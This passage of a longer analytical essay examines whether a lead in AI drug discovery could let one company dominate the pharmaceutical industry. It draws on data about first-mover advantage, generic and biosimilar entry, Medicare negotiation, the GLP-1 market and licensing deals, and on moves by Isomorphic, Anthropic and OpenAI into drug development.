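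IQVIA's data suggest that competition increased. In pharmaphorum's *Is the launch environment really more competitive now?*, an IQVIA executive compares best-selling drug classes from different periods. In the classes that led the market around 2000, such as statins, a new drug arrived about once every three years. In those that led between 2015 and 2021, the rate was almost one a year, and the average number of drugs in a class after 16 years doubled from six to 12. IQVIA chose these classes because they sold well, so the figures describe the markets that a company would most want to dominate.

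If most rivals are already in trials when the first drug wins approval, a leader in AI that picks a target others also find promising can't expect to have the market to itself for long. It would do better to choose a target nobody else has considered, as Insilico may have done with rentosertib.

### Being first or being best

The largest study of whether early drugs sell better is McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage*, by Cha and Yu. It covers 492 launches in 131 drug classes between 1986 and 2012 and measures each drug's share of its class ten years after the first launch. First drugs had market shares about six percentage points higher than later ones. In a class of four, that difference would give the first drug about 29.5% and each of the others 23.5%. The first drug led the market in fewer than half of the classes.

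A head start of a year or less gave no advantage, while one of three years or more gave a fairly large advantage. Large drug companies that came first gained more than ten points, but smaller companies that came first ended up with less than an equal share. This is discouraging for AI-native biotechs, which are mostly small, and for any AI lab that leads its rivals by only a few months.

Cha and Yu's sample may understate the value of being first to market, because it leaves out drugs that had no competitor while under patent. The advantage also seems to be growing, from five points for launches before 2000 to ten points for later ones.

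Schulze and Ringel, of Boston Consulting Group, asked in 2013 whether it was more important for a drug to be first or best. Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success* describes their sample as 53 drugs in 15 classes, each with at least one drug that had annual sales above $600 million. Compared with a drug that was both first and clearly better than existing treatments, an equally good drug that came second earned 12% less, and an average drug that came first earned 8% less. By these figures, being first and being best are worth about the same.

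According to a later part of the same account, an average drug that came first earned only 40% of the ideal. This contradicts the 8% loss, and the 40% figure probably refers to drugs with little medical benefit. The results on delay are more consistent. A follower with a strong medical advantage earned 38% of the ideal if it launched two to five years after the first drug, and about 17% if it launched later.

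L.E.K. Consulting's *When Is It Too Late?* (2025) found a similar penalty in newer data on 189 follow-on drugs that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2023. The 28 that arrived within two years of the first drug averaged about $1,120 million in fifth-year US sales, including some forecasts. The other 161 averaged about $380 million. Only 22 of the 189 sold substantially more than their order of entry predicted, and most of those were clearly safer or more effective than the first drug.

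Large companies sold 18 of those 22 drugs. Small companies launched more than 40 follow-on drugs, and none did better than expected. But L.E.K. measured a company's size three years after launch and counted an acquired company as part of its buyer. A small company with a great drug might have grown large or been bought by then, so these figures probably exaggerate the advantage of starting out large.

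A late drug can still outsell earlier ones if it is good enough. Lipitor was the fifth statin, launched nine years after the first, and its peak sales were twice those of any other statin. Zasocitinib may become another example. AI could help its owner by getting a drug to market sooner or by making it better. A better drug seems more valuable in a crowded class, because rivals can easily erase a lead of a few months but can't easily improve a molecule that is already in Phase 3.

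### What an early rival costs

A drug that earns $3 billion a year for 12 protected years earns $36 billion in total. If a rival takes half its sales after year six, the total drops to $27 billion. If the rival does so after year three, the total drops to $22.5 billion. The figures in the last column are discounted at 11% a year, the cost of capital that Sertkaya and colleagues use.

| When a rival takes half the sales | Total over 12 years ($ billion) | Value at launch ($ billion) |
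|---|---|---|
| Never | 36.0 | 19.5 |
| After year 6 | 27.0 | 16.1 |
| After year 3 | 22.5 | 13.4 |

The leader loses $1.5 billion in sales for each year that the rival saves. If AI cut a follower's design time from 18 months to three, as in the previous section's example, the leader would lose about $1.9 billion, more than twice Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate of the cost of developing a drug. AI that speeds up followers therefore reduces the reward for leading, even if the leader's own AI is slightly better.

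Losing half the market to one rival is fairly ordinary. In a chart in L.E.K. Consulting's *First vs. Best in Class*, the first drug has 58% of the market in a class with two drugs, 43% with three and 30% with five. Later drugs may also bring prices down. *Trends in the costs of drugs launched in the UK* found that launch prices generally fell over time in nine classes where both the first drug and a follower launched between 1981 and 2015.

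In the example, the market stays the same size. But a second drug can also expand the market by attracting new patients, leading insurers to cover the whole class, or helping people for whom the first drug failed. When the market grows this way, the leader's share falls faster than its sales.

### Followers from China

Many of the new followers are Chinese. Chinese companies accounted for 44% of the 1,868 new molecules that entered human trials in 2025, and US companies for 27%, according to *Beyond Efficiency*, a Boston Consulting Group report (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). In 2020 the two countries were about level. The report estimates that a Chinese company takes 50 to 70% as long as a US company to get from a promising molecule to a drug candidate, at 20 to 30% of the cost.

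Much of this speed comes from engineers, contract laboratories and hospitals that can enrol patients quickly. Chinese teams also study foreign papers and patents closely. For example, Wu and colleagues describe how Keymed followed a first-in-class programme with its own antibody, which blocks both TSLP and a related protein, and kept pace with multinational competitors. Generate Biomedicines' asthma drug GB-0895 also targets TSLP. Generate's AI may have produced an excellent antibody, but the drug will have to compete with drugs from companies that reached the same target by other means.

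Chinese companies now also develop drugs that are the first to be tested against their target, or against a particular pair of targets. *The New Geography of Biopharma Innovation* (L.E.K. Consulting, 2026) found that China's share of such drugs from the US, China and Europe rose from about 10% in 2021 to about 40% in 2025. But these drugs were rare in all three regions. Of about 3,800 programmes that entered Phase 1 over the five years, about 3,280 aimed at targets that someone had already tried.

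China's strength in early trials has not yet produced many medicines for the rest of the world. *China outpaces the US in cancer approvals, lags behind on first approvals* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that China approved 94 cancer drugs between 2020 and 2025, while the FDA approved 87. But 30 of the FDA's approvals were the first in the world for their class, compared with six of China's. GlobalData's *Global Reach* (2026) counts only 19 drugs developed by Chinese companies in the past ten years that have won approval outside China.

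Approvals lag behind trials, so these figures partly reflect the Chinese industry of a decade ago. Chinese companies now test some of their drugs directly against global best-sellers, including pembrolizumab. If several win, Western companies could face rivals that compete on price while patents are still in force, which most of them have avoided so far. Axios' *China's rise threatens the drug world's status quo* (2026) describes this as a threat to the industry's "lucrative financial model". Such competition would also threaten an AI leader's profits.

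### When generics arrive

In *Continuing trends in U.S. brand-name and generic drug competition*, Grabowski, Long and colleagues (2021) measured how long drugs sell in the US before their first generic arrives. For drugs whose first generic arrived between 2017 and 2019, the average was 14.1 years overall and 13.0 years for those with annual sales above $250 million in 2008 dollars. These averages had changed little in a decade.

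Successful drugs lose patent protection sooner because they attract challengers. Under US law, a generic company can challenge a drug's patents before they expire, and 93% of the drugs with larger sales faced at least one challenge. The first came six years after launch on average, and each drug had about nine challengers. The patents often survived long enough to give the owner several more years of protection, but owners of successful drugs routinely have to defend them.

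US pharmacists can usually substitute a generic automatically, so the original drug can lose its market with hardly any action by doctors or patients. A year after generics arrived, the drugs with larger sales kept only 18% of units sold. A drug that had earned $3 billion a year would then earn about $540 million if its price stayed the same.

The price of a generic depends on how many companies make it. *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (Conrad and Lutter, 2019), an FDA study, compared generic prices with the original drug's price just before generics arrived, using 181 products that first faced generics between 2015 and 2017.

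| Companies making the generic | Median generic price, as a share of the original's earlier price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 10 or more | 1% |

*Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from ASPE, the US health department's research office, found smaller price reductions in Medicare data. Prices were about 20% lower with around three competitors, and 70 to 80% lower after three years with ten or more. Conrad and Lutter used the prices manufacturers received, which exclude wholesalers' markups, so their figures may overstate buyers' savings. In both studies, large price cuts required several competitors.

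Some drugs never face generic competition. Grabowski and colleagues included only drugs that had faced a generic, so their average leaves out the longest monopolies. *Time to Marketing of Generic Drugs After Patent Expiration in Canada* found that 92 of 121 drugs with expired patents had no generic competition. Small markets probably explain many of these cases, since a generic has to earn enough to cover the cost of getting it approved. A company with many minor drugs could therefore remain the only seller of some of them for a long time, but this would not give it a large share of the industry's sales.

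Using legal means to delay generics, even briefly, can sometimes add as much to a drug's earnings as discovering it faster could. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* found that generics of four successful drugs arrived 7 to 13 months after their main protection expired. The multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone had US sales of $3.1 billion in the year before its first generic. At that rate, its 13 extra months were worth about $3.4 billion in sales.

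### Humira and the slow arrival of biosimilars

Biological drugs keep market exclusivity longer than small-molecule drugs. *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* (2021) found a median of 21.5 years before the first biosimilar, compared with 14.4 years before the first generic for small molecules. The 21.5-year figure is rough because the sample contained only four biological drugs. In the Canadian study, none of the 25 biological drugs with expired patents had a competing copy.

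One reason is that biosimilars are harder to make than generics. A generic company can reproduce a small molecule exactly, but living cells make antibodies, and two cell lines never produce quite the same mixture. The maker of a biosimilar needs a specialised factory and much more evidence that its version works like the original. In most US states, a pharmacist can substitute a biosimilar for the original without asking the doctor only if the FDA has designated it as interchangeable.

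AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira shows how much an owner can add to these barriers. Humira reached the US market at the start of 2003, after Enbrel and Remicade, which block the same inflammatory protein, and then overtook both. In Vivo's *The Shrinking Value Of Best-In-Class And First-In-Class Drugs*, written before biosimilars reached the US, describes how AbbVie kept adding diseases to Humira's approved uses. AbbVie also raised the price by more than 10% a year and lost almost no market share, partly because doctors did not want to switch patients whose disease was under control.

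Humira's main US patent expired in 2016, but by then AbbVie had more than 100 other patents on the drug. A competitor would have had to defeat or avoid all the relevant ones, and each lawsuit could take years. Biosimilar makers settled instead. They could sell in Europe from October 2018 but had to wait until 2023 in the US, where Humira earned most of its money. Humira therefore had no biosimilar competitor in the US for about 20 years.

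Even then, Humira's sales fell more slowly than those of a typical pill. AbbVie reported worldwide Humira sales of $21.2 billion in 2022, $14.4 billion in 2023 and $9.0 billion in 2024. In the first year, the biosimilars won only a few percent of US prescriptions, and most of the drop in revenue came from bigger discounts on Humira. AbbVie paid large rebates to the companies that manage drug benefits for insurers, and those companies could lose the rebates if they favoured a cheaper copy. The biosimilars' share rose quickly only after CVS, one of the largest of these companies, removed Humira from its main lists of covered drugs in April 2024.

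Humira is good evidence that one drug can dominate a market long after losing its technical advantage. Its lasting advantage was legal and commercial rather than scientific. An AI company could buy the same legal advice, but so could every competitor.

The FDA now wants biosimilars to reach the market sooner. In October 2025 it proposed that most biosimilars no longer need a trial comparing their effectiveness with the original's. The agency said such a trial takes one to three years and costs $24 million on average. It also said it would make it easier for biosimilars to qualify as interchangeable. If these changes work as intended, antibodies designed with AI today may have less time without biosimilar competition than Humira did, though patents would still delay some competitors.

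### Medicare price negotiation

US drug makers could traditionally set their own prices until copies arrived. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 changed this for Medicare, the government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Medicare now picks some of the drugs it spends most on and negotiates a maximum price for them. This price can take effect about nine years after approval for a small molecule and 13 years for a biological drug, if no generic or biosimilar is on the market.

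Medicare's first ten negotiated drug prices took effect in January 2026. They were 38 to 79% below list price, but Medicare's insurers were already receiving large rebates on these drugs. The government estimated a saving of about 22% after accounting for those rebates.

Medicare price negotiation costs the owner less than an early rival does. Suppose the $3 billion drug is a pill, Medicare accounts for a third of its sales, and negotiation cuts Medicare's price by 22% for the last three of the 12 years. The owner would lose about $660 million. A 60% cut would cost it $1.8 billion, while a rival that took half the sales after year three would cost it $13.5 billion.

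The law matters more to a company with many successful drugs, because Medicare chooses drugs by how much it spends on them. A company that dominated the industry would probably own many of the drugs chosen each year. The law also gives antibodies four more years than small-molecule drugs before negotiated prices apply. That may influence which types of drug AI companies develop, because most of the AI-discovered drugs in trials so far are small molecules.

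### How Novo Nordisk lost its lead in weight-loss drugs

The best recent example of one company overtaking another is the market for drugs that mimic GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. Eli Lilly helped launch the first one, exenatide, for diabetes in 2005. The Danish company Novo Nordisk then moved ahead with liraglutide, which patients inject once a day instead of twice. Its next drug, semaglutide, needs only one injection a week. Novo began selling it for diabetes as Ozempic in 2018 and for obesity as Wegovy in 2021. In semaglutide's main obesity trial, patients lost about 15% of their weight.

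Novo could not make enough semaglutide, even though it had almost every advantage that should make a lead last: size, decades of experience in diabetes, patents and famous brand names. While the drug was officially in short supply, US law let pharmacies prepare and sell their own versions, and many patients turned to these or waited for an alternative.

Lilly's alternative was tirzepatide, which mimics a second hormone, GIP, as well as GLP-1. The FDA approved it for obesity in November 2023, 29 months after Wegovy, almost exactly the gap that Tufts found in other classes. In a head-to-head trial that Lilly published in 2025, patients lost an average of 20.2% of their weight over 72 weeks on tirzepatide and 13.7% on semaglutide. Semaglutide earned far more than tirzepatide in 2024, but in 2025 tirzepatide overtook it and became the world's best-selling drug, with sales of about $36 billion.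 Novo replaced its chief executive, cut about 9,000 jobs and forecast that its sales would fall in 2026.

Novo's main semaglutide patents also expired in India and China in March 2026, and several Indian companies had prepared copies for launch that month. Novo had introduced Wegovy in China only in November 2024 and in India in June 2025. Most of the 20-year patent term had therefore passed before it could sell the drug for obesity in these two countries, which have about a third of the world's population. In the US, where a patent extension applies, semaglutide should have protection until about 2032, but Medicare's negotiated price takes effect in January 2027. That price will cover Ozempic, Wegovy and the pill Rybelsus because the law counts all three as one drug.

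Novo's lead in obesity lasted about four years, from Wegovy's approval until tirzepatide overtook semaglutide, and ended because a rival had a better molecule. This weakens the winner-takes-all claim. But only Novo and that rival have ever held the lead, and none of the dozens of other companies that have tried to enter the market has come close so far, which strengthens the claim. Both leaders already knew how to develop, manufacture and sell injectable diabetes drugs on a huge scale. If AI gives many more companies good molecules for obesity, these two could still have the advantage in manufacturing and sales.

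### An industry that depends on one class

Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* shows how unusual this class is. Every year Deloitte estimates the return that 20 large drug companies will earn on their drugs in late-stage development by comparing development costs, including failures, with forecast sales. In 2025 the projected return was 7.0% a year. Without drugs that act on GLP-1 or GIP, it was 2.9%, down from 3.8% in 2024.

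| Late-stage drugs of 20 companies, 2025 | All drugs | Without GLP-1 and GIP drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Projected annual return | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Average forecast peak sales per drug | $598 million | $353 million |

Projected returns varied widely between companies. Half had returns of 4.0% or less, and more than three-quarters were below the average. Fierce Pharma's *GLP-1 boom pushes oncology off top spot for late-stage pipeline value* attributes the result mainly to Lilly and Novo. Deloitte warns that reliance on GLP-1 drugs is creating a "bubble" effect.

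Low returns make it hard for a company to grow by reinvesting. Money doubles in about ten years at 7.0% a year and in about 24 years at 2.9%. Both rates are below the 11% cost of capital, so investors could reasonably expect to earn more elsewhere. An AI that raised success rates would raise its owner's returns. But Deloitte finds that AI has not yet reduced the time or cost of drug development at scale. It estimates that bringing a drug to market costs $2.67 billion on average, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier.

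These projections could be badly wrong. Obesity drugs made up only 1% of the forecast value of late-stage drugs in 2022, but about 25% three years later. Forecasters missed the industry's most valuable class until shortly before it took off, and they may miss the next one too. A company whose AI could find such a class a few years early would gain far more than one that slightly improved its average drug.

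### How concentrated the industry is

Individual disease areas can be very concentrated, and one company can lead a field by a wide margin. Among the 20 companies Deloitte analyses, the top three hold about 96% of the forecast value of late-stage obesity drugs. Even in cancer, where 17 of the 20 compete, the top three hold just over half. The real shares are lower because these figures exclude all other companies.

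The drug industry as a whole is not concentrated. Pfizer's 2024 revenue of $63.6 billion was a little under 4% of the $1,646 billion world market, and no drug company sold much more. If no company has more than 4% of a market, the market's concentration index can't exceed 400, which is below the figure of about 490 for developers of frontier AI models.

The leading companies also change places often. Pfizer's revenue rose from about $42 billion in 2020 to $100 billion in 2022, thanks to its COVID-19 vaccine and pill, then fell below $60 billion in 2023. Lilly was not among the ten largest drug companies in 2020, when its revenue was about $25 billion. By 2025 its revenue was about $65 billion, among the highest in the industry, and more than half came from one molecule.

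But most of the companies near the top have been there for decades. Pfizer, Merck, Roche, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, or the companies that merged to form them, have outlived many generations of products by developing or buying new drugs before the old ones lost protection. Size helps a company stay in the leading group, but it has not let any one company pull away from the others.

### Launching drugs faster than they expire

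Supporters of the winner-takes-all claim can still argue that a company with much better AI could stay dominant by launching new drugs faster than its old ones lost patent protection. AbbVie has already managed something similar on a smaller scale. Between 2022 and 2024, annual sales of Humira, once the world's best-selling drug, fell by more than half, or $12.2 billion, while those of two newer drugs for similar diseases, Skyrizi and Rinvoq, rose by about $10 billion. AbbVie's total revenue fell by only 3%.

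If a dominant company launches the same number of drugs every year, its annual sales eventually level off at the number of annual launches times each drug's yearly sales times the number of years each drug sells well. A quarter of the world market is about $411 billion a year. To reach that with drugs that each earn $3 billion a year for 13 years, the company would need between ten and eleven launches annually. If rivals took half of each drug's sales after year three, it would need about 17.

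Few drugs earn $3 billion a year, though. The company would need about 53 launches a year, even with no rivals, if each drug reached the average peak sales that Deloitte forecasts, $598 million. There were 79 launches worldwide in 2025. The company could instead rely on a few enormous products, but it would need about 11 drugs as successful as tirzepatide on the market at the same time.

AI could make those numbers less far-fetched. A company that chose targets much better than its rivals did would have more successes and probably bigger ones, since the most valuable drugs tend to be those that work best. Faster trials would let it replace each drug sooner. It could also design the successor to each of its drugs before anyone else did. Lilly has been testing a possible successor to tirzepatide, called retatrutide, which acts on three hormone receptors instead of two.

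Lilly has to beat its rivals in one drug class, but a company that wanted to dominate the industry would have to beat its rivals in dozens of classes at once, and again with each new generation of drugs. Patent expiry would not stop it if its AI stayed far enough ahead. But rivals would have until each new successor drug arrived to design a better one for the same target.

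## Contracts and acquisitions: who is paid for the gains

An AI company that designs drugs for others usually gets a small payment at signing and a minority share of any later sales, while the drug company gets the drug. Frontier labs mostly rent out their models and get no share of the drugs. To keep most of the profits, an AI company has to develop its own drugs. Isomorphic Labs and Anthropic have started doing so, but neither has yet tested a drug of its own in people.

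### What a headline price is worth

In March 2026 Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico Medicine $115 million upfront for a group of experimental pills. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that Lilly gets an exclusive worldwide licence to develop, make and sell them, and that the companies will also work together on new drugs for targets Lilly chooses. Milestone payments could bring the total to about $2.75 billion, and Insilico would also receive royalties. All the licensed pills are still in preclinical development, so Insilico has given up control of them before anyone knows whether they work.

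The companies have not published a breakdown of the milestones, according to BioSpace's *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico’s AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B*, but a rough estimate of the deal's value is possible. By Sertkaya and colleagues' averages, 8.5% of molecules entering the laboratory stage reach the market. If all $2,635 million of the later payments depended on approval, Insilico could expect about $224 million. Discounted over ten years at an 11% cost of capital, that is worth about $79 million today. Adding the upfront payment gives $194 million, or 7% of the headline figure. The true value is higher if many milestones fall due early in development, and lower if many depend on very large sales. Insilico's shares still rose by as much as 15% the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Insilico Shares Surge on AI Drug Development Deal with Eli Lilly* (2026).

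Small upfront payments are normal for early-stage drugs. *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, cites AstraZeneca's deal with the Chinese drug company CSPC as an example. Isomorphic's first two partnerships, both from January 2024, look similar.

| Deal | Upfront ($ million) | Announced maximum ($ million) | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilly and Insilico | 115 | 2,750 | 4.2% |
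| AstraZeneca and CSPC | 110 | 5,330 | 2.1% |
| Lilly and Isomorphic | 45 | 1,745 | 2.6% |
| Novartis and Isomorphic | 37.5 | 1,237.5 | 3.0% |

According to J.P. Morgan's licensing reports, the upfront share across all drug partnerships was roughly 7% in 2024, so AI companies don't seem to get better terms than anyone else. Evidence from patients changes the price much more than AI does. Takeda paid two-thirds of its maximum price for zasocitinib upfront because the drug had already succeeded in Phase 2.

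Royalties on drugs licensed this early commonly range from a few percent of sales to around 10%. These rates understate the AI company's share of the profit. Suppose a drug sells $3 billion a year, the royalty is 10%, and making and selling the drug takes 40% of sales. The AI company gets $300 million of the $1.8 billion profit, or a sixth. Lilly would keep the other five-sixths, but it would also have paid for the trials and for the drugs that failed.

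An AI company could in theory become very large by collecting royalties without running clinical trials. To match Pfizer's 2024 revenue of $63.6 billion at a 10% royalty, it would need royalties on $636 billion of drug sales, about 39% of the world market. It could also keep that rate only if rivals with similar AI didn't offer drug companies a lower one.

### Isomorphic's partners and its investors

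Isomorphic has since extended its Novartis partnership and added Johnson & Johnson as a partner. Eluri (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, reports that it signed a research deal with Merck (MSD outside North America) in November 2026, two days after announcing its latest funding. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, for a total of $7.7 billion.

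Investors have given Isomorphic about 93 times as much as Lilly and Novartis paid it upfront. Even if Isomorphic earned every milestone payment in those two deals, it would receive about $3 billion, less than half of what it has raised. Its investors must be counting on larger returns, probably from drugs that Isomorphic owns outright.

Isomorphic Labs has its own programmes in cancer and immunology, and plans to spend part of its new funding on infrastructure for clinical development. This is the best evidence so far that a lead in AI can become a lead in the drug market. The company developed IsoDDE, the strongest published drug-design model of early 2026, and can now afford to test its own molecules without having to license them to another company in a deal that pays 3% upfront.

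But $7.7 billion is not much money in this industry. It would pay for about 15 approved drugs at Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate of the cost per drug, which includes failures but not the cost of capital, and about three at Deloitte's estimate of $2.67 billion. A firm that wanted a quarter of the world's launches would need about 20 every year. To reach that share, Isomorphic would have to raise similar sums repeatedly or, as its investors hope, succeed far more often than its rivals.

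Its first trials are also late. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, had hoped to begin them by the end of 2025, but by July 2026 the target was the end of 2026, according to 虎嗅. A year's delay is ordinary for a drug company, but it can use up much of the lead of one whose advantage is its model.

### Anthropic and OpenAI move into drugs

*AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) describes how Anthropic started by selling tools to scientists and then began buying drug companies. Its first purchase was Coefficient Bio in April 2026, reportedly for about $400 million in shares. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reports that Coefficient had fewer than ten employees, so at that price Anthropic paid more than $40 million per employee. It was probably buying people who understand both AI and biology, since a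 company that small can't have had many other assets.

In July Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, whose only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026) describes Mithril's work on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy. Tranbarger used Claude to manage contracts, shipments and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. One treatment went from an idea to tests in mice in less than 18 months, with encouraging early results, according to 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. Anthropic thinks human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

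Mithril shows how few people an early drug programme may now need. That helps newcomers in general at least as much as it helps Anthropic, because Tranbarger did the work as an ordinary Claude customer and anyone else could try the same thing.

Anthropic has also set up a biology laboratory, as Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Anthropic's programmes are for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and that the company expects first-hand experience to help it build better models. Choosing these diseases keeps Anthropic from competing with its customers but limits how much the drugs can earn. The experience may matter more than the earnings for the winner-takes-all claim, because Anthropic can train on data from experiments it runs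 itself.

OpenAI has bought Orchestra Bio, which makes AI agents that help drug companies manage development, according to *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI is combining the agents with Rosalind, its models and tools for life scientists. The agents can, for example, work out how a manufacturing delay would affect a clinical trial. Faster trials could be worth more than better molecules, but OpenAI intends to sell this help to drug companies, so all its customers would get faster trials.

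| Owner | Programme | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Own drugs for cancer and immune diseases | Preclinical, preparing for first trials |
| Isomorphic and partners | Drugs for partners' targets | Preclinical |
| Anthropic | Muscular dystrophy treatment from Mithril | Early results in mice |
| Anthropic | Other drugs for neglected diseases | Preclinical |
| OpenAI | Orchestra Bio | Software for other companies' programmes |
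| Lilly, from Insilico | Licensed pills | Preclinical |

If Anthropic's muscular dystrophy treatment entered trials at the end of 2028 and took the usual ten years, it would be approved around the end of 2038. Very good AI might shorten that to five and a half years, which would bring approval in mid-2034. Trials in rare diseases can be smaller and quicker than average, but researchers still have to wait to see whether children's muscles get weaker or stronger.

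A frontier lab could save itself much of the work by buying an established drug company, which would give it trial teams, factories, a sales force and an archive of failed compounds. Ellis-Taitt reports that Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a lab to do this in 2027. Anthropic listed its shares in November and could use them to pay for such a purchase. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* notes that Anthropic now has to show investors it can keep growing and make a profit, which might make a drug company with steady sales attractive.

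One such purchase would still give the lab only a small part of the industry, since no drug company has much more than 4% of world sales. Like the Pennsylvania Railroad, the lab would also risk driving away its best customers. Drug companies that did not want to send their plans to a rival's servers could switch to another lab's model within weeks.

### What the customers keep

*一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026), summarising Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that nine of the world's ten largest drug companies are Anthropic customers. Each had paid at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September. Nine payments of that minimum would total $900,000, about 1% of the cost of an average Phase 3 trial. The real amounts may be far larger, but Anthropic has not disclosed its revenue from life sciences. Even if ten drug companies each paid an AI lab $500 million a year, the lab would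 collect only about 0.3% of world drug sales.

Novo Nordisk announced a collaboration with Anthropic in September 2026. The companies disclosed no financial details, according to *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026). Novo Nordisk's *Novo and Anthropic will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude* (2026) describes joint work on problems that Novo's scientists choose, starting with tests of Claude Science. It mentions no milestones, royalties or shared ownership of drugs. Anthropic's standard commercial terms give customers ownership of what Claude produces for them and bar Anthropic from training models on their material. Novo is large enough to negotiate its own contract, but it would have little reason to accept worse terms than the standard ones.

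These terms weaken two links in the chain. The lab gets no share of a successful drug, and it does not automatically learn from the trial that proved the drug worked. A drug company that pays to use Claude learns from its own trials and can use those lessons with another lab's model next year.

At least one frontier lab has considered asking for a share of the gains. In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, licensing deals and prices based on results would let OpenAI share in the value created. A 1% royalty on a drug that sells $3 billion a year for 13 years would come to $390 million. But a drug company would agree to pay it only if OpenAI's model were much better than one available for an ordinary subscription. That seems unlikely when the leading lab is only a few months ahead, unless a lab keeps its best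 model for customers who agree to share their gains.

Anthropic seems to be moving the other way. Its Life Sciences Verification Program reportedly lets trusted institutions use its most capable models with looser biological safeguards. This narrows the gap between what Anthropic's own drug researchers can use and what its customers can use.

#### What partners have gained so far

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names six partners: BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and the investment firm The Column Group. The clearest gain was in paperwork. At Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven possible ones they had missed. People spent less than three hours on the review, down from more than 25. Claude also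 drafted a regulatory document in four hours, which normally takes about three months.

Some laboratory results are good too. Divergence, which works on food allergy, got about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. Of those that passed early screening, 20 could strip the allergy antibody IgE off immune cells, and three did so better than the standard drug. BigHat tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks and improved binding more than tenfold in the best case.

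Anthropic chose which results to publish, and none of them shows that a drug is more likely to work in patients. Even if they are representative, the saved hours and better antibodies belong to the partners, who can use them to compete with each other. The Column Group is using Claude to set up a new company, Pleiades, that will run many drug programmes with a small team. In this case, selling AI creates a competitor for everyone developing drugs, including Anthropic.

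The Decoder reports that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, thinks new AI models could cut drug development from 12 years to seven or eight and raise success rates from 8% to 16%. A firm that achieved this alone would move well ahead of its rivals, but Novartis buys its AI from suppliers that also serve them. *After ‘dropping a bomb’ in AI drug development space* (Gibney, 2026) lists Lilly, GSK, Bristol Myers Squibb, Novartis, Pfizer and Roche among the companies that signed with Chai Discovery in 2026, and Gilead has now joined them. Executives from Bristol Myers Squibb and Genentech, which Roche owns, praise Claude in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*.

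| Drug company | Some of its AI suppliers |
|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | Insilico, Isomorphic, Chai |
| Novartis | Isomorphic, Chai |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Anthropic, Chai |
| Roche | Anthropic, Chai |
| Merck | Isomorphic |
| Novo Nordisk | Anthropic |

Drug companies that share AI suppliers can still differ. Chai is building Pfizer a model with Pfizer's own data, and Lilly combines all these contracts with TuneLab and a huge archive. If any company turns AI contracts into a lasting lead, it could plausibly be Lilly, a drug company that has never had the best general-purpose AI.

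### What became of the first AI drug companies

The first generation of AI-native biotechs did badly on the stock market. Exscientia listed in New York in 2021 at a value of nearly $3 billion, and three years later Recursion bought it with shares worth about $688 million. Recursion's own shares, which it sold at $18 in 2021, traded below $5 at the end of 2025. BenevolentAI listed in Amsterdam in 2022 at a value of about €1.5 billion, then delisted in 2025 and merged into a private company.

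Biotech shares fell sharply after 2021, so AI doesn't explain all of the decline. But a company that had turned a lead in AI into better drugs should have outperformed the sector, and these three didn't.

Insilico has fared better. It listed in Hong Kong in December 2025, and it has money from Lilly and a drug in Phase 3. Ilancheran writes in *The 2026 Pharma R&D AI Sourcing Map* that suppliers of AI to drug companies are consolidating. Ellis-Taitt thinks smaller specialists have little time to show that they offer something the frontier labs can't build or buy.

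Investors are still interested in AI drug companies but have become more selective. Eluri reports that AI-enabled companies had raised five of the year's ten largest private biotech rounds by September 2026. Investors now say that using AI is no longer enough to get funding and that they prefer companies with drugs already in trials, but they then made their largest investment ever in Isomorphic, which has no drugs in trials. Money for AI drug companies is concentrating in a few of them, which could help a leader stay ahead if the money is well spent.

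### Which firms gain from better prediction

Contracts show who has agreed to pay whom. Economists have also tried to measure which firms actually get more out of AI.

Bowen Lou and Lynn Wu, in *AI on Drugs* (2021), measured drug companies' AI capability from their patents and job adverts, then counted the new drug-target pairs that each company took into preclinical studies. Companies with more AI capability found more of these pairs. The effect was strongest for drugs that worked by a known mechanism and had moderately novel chemistry. AI helped less with diseases that had no existing treatment, with entirely new kinds of molecule, and with close copies of old ones.

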